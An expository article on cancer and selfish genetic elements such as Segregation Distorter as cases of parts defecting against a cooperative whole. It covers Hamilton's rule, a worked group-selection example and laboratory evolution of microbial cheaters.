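# Cancer and selfish genetic elements as precedents for defection inside cooperative systems

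## What it means for a part to defect against the whole

A tumour is a mass of cells that descend from one of the body's own cells and keep dividing when their neighbours have stopped. They use oxygen and sugar that other organs deliver, but do little of the work that healthy cells in the same tissue do. Segregation Distorter, a cluster of linked genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, gains its advantage differently. A male fly that inherits the cluster from only one parent would normally pass it to half of his offspring, but he passes it to nearly all of them because the cluster kills sperm that carry the matching chromosome from his other parent. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that are passed to all or nearly all offspring when paired with a vulnerable chromosome.

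A tumour and a selfish stretch of DNA have little in common physically, but each belongs to a whole, meaning a collective that its parts make up and depend on, such as a body, a genome or an insect colony. Each leaves more copies of itself than the parts around it do, using resources that those parts help to supply. This harms the other parts. The patient with the tumour sickens, and the fly carrying the selfish DNA loses about half of his sperm. Biologists call such a part a cheater and its behaviour defection. These words come from human dealings, but in biology they don't imply that a cell or gene intends anything.

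### Selection on parts and on wholes

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) gives the standard account of natural selection, which requires units that multiply, have offspring that resemble them, and vary. If some variants leave more copies than others, those variants become more common. Parts of an organism can meet these conditions too. Body cells divide, pass their mutations to their daughter cells, and differ in how fast they divide. Genes copy themselves, with occasional errors, and some versions reach more sperm or eggs than others.

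Selection can therefore act on parts and wholes in opposite directions at the same time. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster spreads among the cells of one body while lowering the odds that this body leaves children. How far it spreads depends on which process is faster and on whether the part can outlive the whole. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) distinguishes short-sighted cheats, which spread within a host but not to new hosts, from long-sighted ones, which do both. Tumours are short-sighted in this sense, since with rare exceptions their cells die with the patient and the next tumour has to evolve anew in somebody else. Segregation Distorter is long-sighted because it passes to the next generation inside the sperm, so improvements to it accumulate, and fly populations around the world carry it.

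### Hamilton's rule and relatedness

If selection acts on parts, it is odd that most parts behave so well. A liver cell works all its life and leaves no descendants outside the body. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton published the best-known answer in 1964. By Hamilton's rule, as Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states it, selection favours a cooperative behaviour if

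*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Cost and benefit are both in units of fitness, roughly the number of offspring lost or gained. Full siblings in an ordinary sexual species have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper gives up. Between clones *r* is 1, and any help that does more good than it costs will spread. The liver cell is a clone of the cells that make sperm or eggs. By keeping the body alive it helps copies of its own genes into the next generation.

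Relatedness measures how much more likely a partner is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. This differs from the fraction of DNA that two individuals share. Any two members of a species share nearly all of their DNA, but this alone does nothing for cooperation, because a cheater shares it too. Leeks and colleagues give a simple case in which *N* unrelated viral lineages infect a cell in equal numbers. The average relatedness inside that cell is 1/*N*, since each genome has relatedness 1 to its own clone-mates and 0 to everything else, so it falls from 1 with a single lineage to 0.1 with ten.

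Relatedness can also differ from gene to gene. Two cells in a body may have identical genomes except for one mutation, which has disabled a gene that restrains division in one of them. For that trait, the relatedness between the mutant and its normal neighbours is 0. A cheater can therefore arise in a body of clones, and clonality protects the body only as long as its cells copy their DNA accurately.

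Biologists still argue over how much the rule explains. In its most general form, *r*, *b* and *c* are statistics that a researcher fits to a population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that this version covers every case of natural selection, even those where *r* is zero, so it may explain little about any one case. In response, *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) derives a family of nested rules for the different ways individuals affect each other's fitness. The simple rule works where costs and benefits just add up, as in the example that follows.

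### Two groups of ten

In a simple model, twenty individuals live in two separate groups of ten, and each is either a cooperator or a cheater. If the share of cooperators in a group is *x*, each cooperator there leaves 1 + 2*x* offspring and each cheater leaves 1.5 + 2*x*. Every member of the group receives the shared benefit, 2*x*, and a cheater leaves an extra 0.5 offspring because it contributes nothing. Offspring resemble their parents and stay in the group.

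| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheaters at the start | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 10 and 10 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.8 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per cheater | 3.3 | 1.7 | |
| Cooperators and cheaters afterwards | 25.2 and 3.3 | 1.2 and 15.3 | 26.4 and 18.6 |
| Share of cooperators, before | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of cooperators, after | 88.4% | 7.3% | 58.7% |

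In both groups, each cheater has half an offspring more than each cooperator. Cooperators still rise from 50 to 58.7 percent of the total because group A, which is mostly cooperators, grows from 10 to 28.5 members, while group B grows from 10 to 16.5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The unequal growth of the groups adds 10.7 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and cheating inside the groups takes away 2.0.

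Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. One cooperator in a group of ten raises *x* by a tenth, which gives each member, including itself, 0.2 more offspring. The cooperator loses 0.5 offspring and gains back 0.2, a net loss of 0.3, while the other nine members gain 1.8 between them. On average, 80 percent of a cooperator's groupmates are cooperators, compared with 20 percent of a cheater's, and the difference gives a relatedness *r* of 0.6. So *rb* is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, well above 0.3, and cooperation spreads. If both groups instead have five of each type, cooperators leave 2 offspring each and cheaters 2.5. The groups then grow at the same rate, and the cooperators' share drops from 50 to 44.4 percent.

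*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* treats kin selection (the reasoning behind Hamilton's rule) and the modern form of group selection as equivalent descriptions, which explains why the two calculations agree. An older form of group selection held that cooperation evolves because cooperative groups do better. It left out the cheaters' advantage within each group, which must also be counted.

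The cooperators' gain is temporary. If the two groups stay apart under the same formula, the overall share of cooperators climbs to about 75 percent in the fifth generation, then starts to fall. By then group A holds about 94 percent of all individuals, so its faster growth can hardly raise the overall share any further, while cooperators steadily lose share inside the group. Their overall share is down to about 45 percent by the thirteenth generation and keeps falling. Real groups also run out of food or space. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) analyses groups with a maximum size, and there too the effect works only if the groups break up and re-form after a short time, because cooperative groups have their advantage in early growth.

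Merging groups and dividing them again helps cooperators only if the new groups differ in their share of cooperators. If the 45 offspring merge and then divide into groups that all contain 58.7 percent cooperators, the share falls to 53.6 percent one generation later. Small groups of founders avoid this because chance gives some of them many cooperators and others few. *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles* (2015) models such a cycle of founding, growth and merging to examine whether cooperation could start from one mutant cell. In *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, the outcome depends on the number of founders per group and the time between mergers, and repeated regrouping can hold cooperators at a stable share.

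Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced Simpson's paradox in artificial groups of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, where some members made a shared product and others did not. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, a review, compares that result with a study that looked for the paradox in small colonies of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and found no sign of it. Whether cooperation increases depends on how groups form and how much they differ, which cannot be determined for a given species from the arithmetic alone.

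### What counts as cheating

The cheaters in the example were cheaters by stipulation, but identifying cheaters in nature requires a definition. Melanie Ghoul, Ashleigh Griffin and Stuart West proposed one in 2014, in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*. They define cooperation as a trait that benefits another individual and that evolved at least partly because of that benefit. A trait is cheating if it raises the cheater's inclusive fitness and lowers the cooperator's, and if both effects occur because the cheater, rather than another cooperator, receives the benefit of the cooperation. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on its own offspring plus its effect on the offspring of others, weighted by relatedness. A part therefore cheats when it gains copies by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share, and harms the other parts by doing so.

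Cheating differs from damage because the cheater gains. A worn-out muscle cell that contracts feebly burdens the body, but it leaves no extra copies of itself, so its weakness doesn't spread. Researchers have often confused the two. A working group at UC Santa Barbara reviewed studies of cheating between species that cooperate for mutual benefit and found plenty of low-quality partners, but little evidence that they profited at their partners' expense. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* applies a similar standard to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. A strain that makes few spores on its own counts as a cheater only if, when mixed with another strain, it exploits its partner enough to gain an advantage.

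A parasite from outside, such as a tapeworm, gains at the whole's expense but was never one of its parts. Leeks and colleagues treat cheating as a special form of parasitism, in which the exploiter uses a cooperative trait in the same way that cooperators use it. Their definition includes the cuckoo, which has other birds raise its young. They also discuss a narrower definition that requires the cheater to descend from cooperators, which excludes the cuckoo. Tumour cells meet even the narrower definition, since their ancestors were ordinary working cells. Segregation Distorter arguably does too, because its main gene is a truncated duplicate of *RanGAP*, which helps to run transport in and out of the cell nucleus.

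Ordinary competition is the hardest to distinguish from defection, because in both cases one type replaces another. A bacterium that digests sugar more efficiently than its neighbours will displace them without exploiting anything they do. Leeks and colleagues describe an experiment that can distinguish the two cases by growing the types separately and then together. If one type is cheating on the other, three results should appear.

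- Alone, the cooperator grows better than the cheater.
- In a mixture, the cheater grows better than the cooperator.
- The cooperator does worse in the mixture than it did alone.

The efficient sugar-eater fails at the first step, since it also grows better alone. DI PV1, a defective form of poliovirus, passes all three. It has lost the genes for the protein shell that carries the virus from cell to cell, so it cannot spread by itself. In a cell that also contains normal poliovirus, it uses the normal virus's shells, and it copies itself faster because its genome is shorter. It ends up with more than 1,000 times as many genomes inside shells as the normal virus that made the shells.

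Segregation Distorter fits this scheme less neatly, because nobody can grow a gene on its own and the cluster gains by killing rivals rather than by withholding a contribution. The genes in a fly jointly build a body that makes sperm, and each ordinarily has an even chance of getting into any given sperm. Segregation Distorter uses that body but skews the odds in its own favor. It fails to contribute its share in a looser sense than the poliovirus does, though the effect on the other genes is much the same.

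### How wholes form and stay together

Bodies and genomes are themselves products of evolution. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life grew more complex through a small number of steps, in many of which things that had replicated independently became able to replicate only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes. One single-celled organism began living inside another, and the pair became the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. Cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count such a step as complete only when the parts can no longer reproduce without the whole and so little conflict remains among them that the whole behaves as a single individual. Cellular slime moulds meet neither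 condition, since their cells live separately, crowd together only in harsh conditions, and include cheaters that do well.

Satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough to achieve this. The rule can hold at low relatedness if the benefit of helping is large, but the parts' interests will still differ over who should reproduce, and West and colleagues argue that no increase in the benefit makes up for this. A whole can limit this conflict in two ways. It can align the parts' interests, so that a part has no better way of multiplying its genes than to help the whole reproduce. A body that grows from one cell does this, because all its cells begin with relatedness 1 to each other. Alternatively, the whole can keep parts from gaining by cheating. Honeybee workers can lay their own eggs, but other workers destroy so many of them that a worker gains little by laying.

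Biologists disagree about how much each has mattered. West and colleagues think that cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies mainly because their interests coincided, and that repression of cheating played a small part, with the egg-destroying insects as an important exception. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma goes further and thinks conflict played almost no role in how these wholes began. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees with him about the first multicellular bodies, which were small clones with too few cell divisions for mutants to matter. But he adds that those bodies could start free of conflict only because their genomes had already brought selfish genes under control. Larger bodies required more cell divisions, which raised the chance that a mutation would produce a cell that multiplied at the body's expense.

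## Cheaters that evolved in laboratory microbes

Some microbes cooperate closely enough that researchers can let cheaters evolve among them and measure the damage. Nobody can rerun the evolution of large bodies to see how often cheater cells appear, but a bacterial population can pass through 1,000 generations in less than a year. Researchers freeze samples during the experiment so they can later thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same dish as its descendants. They can also choose which cells meet, which lets them place the same strain among close relatives or among strangers. In the wild, organisms living in these two situations usually differ in many other ways.

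### Collapse and recovery in *Myxococcus*

When food runs out, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* crawl together into mounds called fruiting bodies. Some of them turn into tough spores, and most of the others die. In 2000, Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski examined lines of this bacterium that had spent 1,000 generations in liquid with plenty of food. The cells never needed to make spores there, and several lines had become bad at it. The researchers mixed clones from these lines with the ancestor and starved them together. Clones from several lines made up a larger share of the spores than of the starting mixture.

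Selection could not have favoured cheating in the liquid, where there were no fruiting bodies to exploit. The lines had lost an ability they didn't use, and their success as cheaters was a side effect that appeared only when they met cooperators again.

*Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* describes mixtures in which a *Myxococcus* cheater called GJV32 made up 1 percent of the cells at the start and about 25 percent of the living spores at the end. It left about 33 times as many spores per starting cell as the cooperators did. The size of such an advantage depends on conditions, including what the cells ate beforehand. In *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, cheaters that gained an advantage after growing on rich food generally gained less, or nothing, after growing on poor food.

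An advantage of this size can't last, because one more round of it would take GJV32 from 25 to about 92 percent of the spores and leave few cooperators to build the next fruiting bodies. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and cooperators through several rounds of starvation and regrowth, and the outcome depended on the cheater. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency and hardly affected the total number of cells. Others persisted after the whole population had crashed. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived, and in others everything died.

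Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues reported in 2006 that a single mutation had turned an obligate cheater, which could make spores only by exploiting others, back into a strain that could make them by itself. They named the new strain Phoenix. It outcompeted both the cheater it came from and the original cooperator, and the cheater could not exploit it. In *Comprehensive mutation identification* (2006), Velicer, Raddatz and colleagues set out to find every mutation that the lineage had accumulated as it evolved from cooperator to cheater and back. Phoenix is a single case, so it is little evidence of how often cheaters recover, but it shows that the loss of a cooperative ability can be reversible, at least when most of the underlying genes remain intact.

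### What happens when relatedness falls

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, also called a social amoeba, has a similar life cycle. Its cells hunt bacteria alone in the soil and gather when they starve. About 80 percent of them become spores, and the rest die to form a stalk that lifts the spores off the ground. A strain cheats if it supplies more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk. Some strains cheat in mixtures but fruit normally on their own, and these can spread without endangering the fruiting body. Obligate cheaters can endanger it because they can't fruit on their own.

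In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested how these amoebae evolve when relatedness stays low. They started 24 lines from one clone and put each through 31 rounds of growth and starvation, or about 290 generations. In every round they mixed the spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on a fresh plate, so a new mutant nearly always had neighbours without its mutation. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, who later sequenced the frozen lines, report in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023) that 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31 percent of clones could no longer form a fruiting body alone, and in the worst line 69 percent could not, while the ancestor had no such clones. In mixtures with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the share of non-fruiting cells rose.

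The inability to fruit might have spread for some other reason, such as helping the cells to feed. Walker and colleagues tested this with lines that they moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae could starve and gather. After 30 rounds, none of the 2,060 clones they examined, ancestors included, had lost the ability to fruit, although about 3 percent made misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison isn't exact, because these lines descended from wild strains and the original ones from a laboratory strain, but the gap between 0 and 31 percent is large. Sequencing also found mutations in *grlG*, a gene for a cell-surface receptor, in 14 of the 24 original lines, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

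Kuzdzal-Fick's 24 lines all evolved at low relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared low and high relatedness in the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. The mould grows as a network of filaments, and neighbouring networks can fuse. Nuclei then travel through the shared network and compete to get into its spores. They kept eight lines of a normal strain, sown so densely that all the young colonies fused into one, and eight lines of a mutant that couldn't fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony of clones.

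After 31 transfers, the lines that couldn't fuse made as many spores as their ancestor. All eight lines that could fuse made fewer, on average a third as many. Each contained a type that grew poorly and made few spores when alone. Most of these types became relatively more common when the researchers mixed them with nine times as many ancestral spores. They did this mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production and made few extra spores of their own, which fits with them taking resources from the cooperators' part of the network.

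The two treatments used different strains, so something other than fusion could have caused the difference. Bastiaans and colleagues therefore competed three of the evolved types against a version of the ancestor that they couldn't fuse with, and the evolved types lost their advantage. Those that grew poorly alone should have lost badly. One of them made about 64 times fewer spores alone than the ancestor did. Yet they roughly matched the ancestor in competition, perhaps because they fed on enzymes or cell contents that leaked from their neighbours. Preventing fusion thus stopped most of the cheating in this fungus, though probably not all of it.

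In both treatments, the fungus passed through single spores at every transfer, but in the fusing lines the colonies merged soon after germination and relatedness fell again.

A *Myxococcus* experiment from January 2026 complicates the link between small numbers of founders and cooperation. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) took populations through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and feeding on other bacteria, moving either 1 percent or 15 percent of the cells to fresh food after each cycle. The 1 percent populations kept their ability to make spores and grew better than before. In the 15 percent populations, spore-making declined on average, and good and poor spore-makers coexisted. One poor spore-maker did better next to a good one from the same population than alone, while the good one did worse.

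This fits the expectation that fewer founders mean less cheating. But *Myxococcus* cells also cooperate to kill prey and to germinate, and both abilities improved in the 15 percent regime and declined in the 1 percent regime. In a germination test, all the spores of a 15 percent clone sprouted within four hours, and none of the spores of a 1 percent clone did. Even the 1 percent transfer carried about 100,000 cells, far more than a single founder. In Kalathera and colleagues' computer model, transfer size alone made no difference. The model reproduced both outcomes only when the researchers changed how much fitness cells lost by cooperating and how far cells could keep the benefits to themselves. The experiment shows that one kind of cooperation can thrive while another declines in the same population, but it doesn't isolate relatedness as the cause.

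### Why cheaters often stay in the minority

Bastiaans and colleagues kept the fusing *Neurospora* lines going to 41 transfers, and seven of the eight still contained both cheaters and cooperators. In one of the seven, a cheater became more frequent when it was rare and less frequent when it was common, a pattern called negative frequency dependence. In the eighth line, the cheater had an advantage at every frequency and replaced the cooperators.

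Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, provides a simple explanation for such mixtures. It can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The reaction happens at the cell wall, and *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) estimates that a cell captures only about 1 percent of the sugar it releases. The rest drifts to nearby cells. In 2009, Jeff Gore and colleagues engineered a strain that made no invertase and so avoided the burden of producing it. When they grew this cheater with normal yeast, the two strains settled into a stable mixture in most cases.

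When cheaters are common, free sugar is scarce, and the 1 percent that a cooperator keeps adds more to its growth than making the enzyme takes away. When cooperators are common, every cell has plenty of sugar and the same 1 percent adds little, so cheaters grow faster. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Relatedness plays no part in this explanation. Cooperators should do better still if they keep a larger share of the benefit, and *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, another yeast study, found that they do.

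A stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters can still be fragile. In a 2013 study, Alvaro Sanchez and Gore followed hundreds of mixed yeast populations for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough cooperators reached a steady mixture about as dense as a population without cheaters. Small populations died out, even though their share of cooperators was rising, because too few cells were releasing sugar for any of them to grow well. Cheaters also made populations less able to recover from a sudden shock, which a cell count under good conditions would not have shown.

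In some conditions, a mixture of cheaters and cooperators outgrows a population of pure cooperators. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found this in yeast, using both experiments and a mathematical model, in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. One reason is that yeast uses sugar wastefully when sugar is plentiful, so slightly less enzyme can mean more cells in total. The harm cheaters do to their neighbours is therefore not always harm to the group, although the higher total doesn't mean that the cooperators themselves benefit from the cheaters' presence.

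How often cheaters meet cooperators also matters, as an experiment with another yeast shows. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, used two strains that had evolved in an earlier experiment on sinking. One strain grows in clusters that sink four to five times as fast as single cells but multiply more slowly. The other grows as single cells, which sink quickly only if they stick to the first strain's clusters. Every day for 15 days, or about 60 generations, the researchers let the yeast settle for seven minutes and started the next culture using only the yeast at the bottom of the tube.

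The single cells declined even in the densest cultures, but they declined faster when the researchers diluted the yeast before letting it settle, because fewer of them met a cluster to ride on. Zorrilla González and Travisano fitted curves to 15 days of data and extrapolated that the cheaters would level off at a low frequency, which also depended on density. They showed more directly that cheaters sank less well at low density, by counting cells before and after settling.

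### Cooperators that resist

In the yeast experiments, cheating could reach a limit without the cooperators changing, but cooperators can also evolve. In *Cheater-resistance is not futile*, Khare, Santorelli and colleagues (2009) made random mutations in a population of *Dictyostelium* and let it develop together with a cheater. Mutants that the cheater could not exploit became more common. They found that a strain could resist the cheater without exploiting other strains itself, so the spread of resistance need not replace one exploiter with another. They called this kind of resistance noble.

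Pauline Manhes and Velicer kept *Myxococcus* cooperators in continual contact with a cheater that had a defective *csgA*, a gene for signalling between cells. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a review of cooperation in this species, the cooperators evolved a strain that could suppress the cheater, perhaps by producing an inhibitor that nobody has identified.

*Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that *Myxococcus* cooperators can become resistant to cheaters even while evolving without them. The cheater GJV32, which rose from 1 to 25 percent when mixed with its usual victim, lost this advantage against three strains that shared a mutation in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the machinery that reads DNA. The mutation changes how hungry the cells must be before they start building fruiting bodies. A cheater exploits particular signals and timings,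 so a cooperator whose development drifts away from these may escape it by accident. Resistance is therefore easier to evolve than it would be if it required an arms race with cheaters, and finding it in a population doesn't prove that cheaters were ever a serious problem there.

### Mats that reproduced through their cheaters

In all these cases, cooperators survive cheaters, resist them or lose to them. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that gave cheaters a use. In an unstirred tube, some mutants of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows their growth. Cheaters arise when further mutations stop some cells from making it, and they multiply inside the mat and weaken it until it falls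 apart.

In one treatment, the researchers removed the cheaters and started new mats from fragments of old ones. In the other, a mat reproduced only through its cheaters, which left the mat as single cells and later produced new mat-formers. Max Planck Society's *From single cells to multicellular life* compares these cheaters to a germ line, the cells that can produce offspring. Mats became more viable under both treatments, as long as they competed with each other.

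When mats reproduced from fragments, better mats had faster-growing cells, but when they reproduced through cheaters, the mats improved while their cells, measured individually, did not. Hammerschmidt and colleagues call this a separation of the group's fitness from that of its parts. They also saw the beginnings of a genetic switch between the mat-forming and the free-living state. Cheaters make no glue and so destroy a mat in the short term, but in this treatment they could leave descendants only by producing a working mat in the next phase, so their long-term success depended on the mat's.

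The experimenters imposed this life cycle, which the bacteria would not have followed in an ordinary tube. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* discusses a natural setting that might have the same effect, a pond where mats form around separate reeds. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat dies, cells from another can settle in its place. No one knows whether any real lineage became multicellular this way.

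### Do such cheaters occur in nature?

Wild microbes cheat less than one might expect from these experiments. Bozdag and Greig (2014) tested 110 wild yeast strains in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, and all of them made invertase. MacLean and colleagues had described wild yeast as varying in this ability, and biologists had cited such variation as the main evidence that yeast cheats outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig propose that yeasts may instead differ because their habitats contain different amounts of sucrose. According to Walker and colleagues, nobody has found an obligate cheater in a natural population of *Dictyostelium*.

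Laboratory cheaters also do badly against wild strains. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* describes a *Myxococcus* strain that cheats on its close laboratory relative but failed to cheat on 23 natural isolates from around the world. Conflict between wild isolates is often more severe than cheating. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, most mixtures of them led to open conflict, which sometimes drove one strain extinct. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild *Dictyostelium* strains for ten social generations in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*. One strain won in every high-relatedness population, while three persisted in the low-relatedness ones. Cheating could not explain which strains persisted at low relatedness.

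These findings suggest that laboratory cheaters are largely products of mixing that microbes rarely experience in the soil. Bastiaans and colleagues accept this for their own fungus, *Neurospora*. Wild colonies recognise and reject most unrelated colonies, and their spores usually scatter before they grow, but the experiments deliberately removed these protections. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) explains that if each *Dictyostelium* group grows from a single cell, most cheaters end up among other cheaters and have no cooperators to exploit. This reasoning would explain why obligate cheaters are absent in the wild, where relatedness is high.

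The absence of cheaters in the wild doesn't by itself show that high relatedness keeps them out, because cheaters might rarely arise. The laboratory lines rule out that explanation for *Dictyostelium* and *Neurospora*, since cheating evolved in most of the low-relatedness lines of both. But they can't show that relatedness alone keeps cheaters out in the wild. In *Dictyostelium discoideum*, shortened stalks may limit the success of obligate cheaters even at low relatedness, because groups that contain them don't raise their spores as high. This disadvantage hardly mattered in the 2011 experiment, since the researchers moved the spores by hand.

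There is also some direct evidence of cheating in nature. La Fortezza and Velicer (2021) note in *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* that single wild fruiting bodies of *Myxococcus* contain strains that develop badly alone, and that some of these cheat on neighbours that develop better. For *Dictyostelium*, the evidence comes from genomes. Washington University in St. Louis' *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?* describes a comparison of 20 strains from the eastern United States at 140 genes that can turn an amoeba into a cheater when disabled. The researchers found old variants persisting side by side, which fits a long stalemate in which each type does well when it is rare. An arms race should instead have left signs of new variants sweeping through the population one after another. This evidence is indirect, because the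 same genes have other functions that selection could also be acting on.

Close kinship doesn't stop new cheaters from appearing. A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) estimates from bacterial mutation rates that a *Myxococcus* fruiting body should contain at least dozens of different mutants, even if all its cells descend from a single cell. Selection or chance removes most of these mutants, but a few may be cheaters that multiply within the group.

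## Cancer as cheating among cells

Cheaters that arise in a human body have far longer to multiply than those in a *Myxococcus* fruiting body, because a human body keeps replacing its cells for decades, while a fruiting body forms in days. Since the 1970s, some cancer researchers have described tumours as populations of cells that evolve by natural selection. Calling those cells cheaters is a stronger claim, and testing it requires a list of what body cells normally contribute.

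### Six forms of cooperation

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five kinds of cooperation that a body depends on, which it calls the foundations of multicellularity. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) adds a sixth, which is that cells stay in place.

| Form of cooperation | In healthy tissue | In cancer |
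|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Most skin cells stop dividing once they have specialised | Cells no longer respond to signals to stop |
| Controlled death | A cell with badly damaged DNA destroys itself | The cell survives and passes on the damage |
| Division of labour | Young blood cells mature into types with particular jobs | In leukaemia, immature blood cells multiply without maturing |
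| Resource sharing | Blood vessels supply all the cells of a tissue | Tumour cells release signals that make new vessels grow towards them |
| Upkeep of surroundings | Cells maintain the mesh of proteins between them | Tumour cells release enzymes that digest the mesh |
| Staying in place | Cells lining an organ hold on to each other and to the membrane beneath | Cells detach and settle in other organs |

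The sixth entry fills a gap in the 2015 list, which could explain how a tumour breaks through tissue but not why its cells leave for distant organs. Maley and colleagues also point out that most of these behaviours are older than bodies. Single-celled organisms slow their division when food runs short, and bacteria in biofilms build a shared matrix. The ability to regulate such behaviour through signals from the group, for the group's benefit, evolved later, with bodies.

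To find out how widespread the breakdown is, Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature on seven lineages that evolved complex bodies independently. They found cancer-like growths in animals, land plants, both major groups of fungi, red algae and brown algae. Among green algae, they found none in sea lettuce and its relatives but found some in *Volvox*, a simpler alga that lives as a ball of cells. In some *Volvox* mutants, the small cells that propel the colony enlarge and turn into reproductive cells. Tumours can be common even in simple animals. In the Philippines, 39 percent of one kind of reef coral had them.

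Tumours that invade other tissue or spread are much rarer outside the animal kingdom. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place, and plants have no bloodstream to carry loose cells. The few exceptions include a mutant form of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* that grows quickly, stays unspecialised and overruns neighbouring colonies. Part of the difference may come from researchers having studied cancer far more in animals than in other organisms.

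The survey is better evidence that this disorder is widespread than that cells gain from it. Aktipis and colleagues mostly inferred the type of cheating from how a growth looked. They counted a mass of cells as cheating on cell division or cell death, and disorganised tissue as cheating on division of labour. But cells can form a disorganised mass without having outcompeted their neighbours. Bacteria and insects cause many plant galls, and nobody knew whether mutations caused the growths in brown algae. Direct evidence of selection among cells comes from DNA.

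### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Evolution inside a body starts with a mutation in one cell. Most mutations make no difference to the cell, but occasionally one helps the cell outgrow its neighbours, and the cell's descendants form a clone that spreads through the tissue. Cancer biologists call such a mutation a driver. For a long time they inferred these early steps mainly from finished tumours, which contain only the clones that succeeded.

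In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) looked at healthy skin instead. They sequenced 74 genes linked to cancer in 234 small samples of eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73 who had had surgery for drooping lids. Although the skin was normal under the microscope, between 18 and 32 percent of the cells carried a driver mutation, and each square centimetre contained about 140 separate driver mutations.

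Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, then examined 844 samples from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. The oesophagus gets no sunlight, and in middle age its cells had about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells, but clones with cancer-associated mutations were more common there. In middle-aged and elderly donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had a mutation in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps cells specialise, and 2 to 37 percent had one in *TP53*, a tumour suppressor gene. In the three donors under 40, only 1 to 6 percent of cells had a *NOTCH1* mutation.

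Both studies detected selection by comparing mutations that change a protein with mutations in the same genes that leave it unchanged. If neither kind affected a clone's growth, their ratio, corrected for how often each arises, would be 1. If the ratio is *w*, selection accounts for 1 − 1/*w* of the protein-changing mutations. In the oesophagus, the ratio was 8.6 for mutations that cut a protein short, so about 88 percent of those were in detectably large clones because they helped the clones grow. For mutations that swap one amino acid for another, the ratio was 2.2 and the share about 55 percent.

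Later studies have found broadly similar results. *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality* estimates that about 15 percent of healthy skin cells have *NOTCH1* mutations and 5 percent have *TP53* mutations. According to the review *Mutational Landscapes of Normal Skin and Their Potential Implications*, researchers have found clones with cancer driver mutations in nearly all normal tissues.

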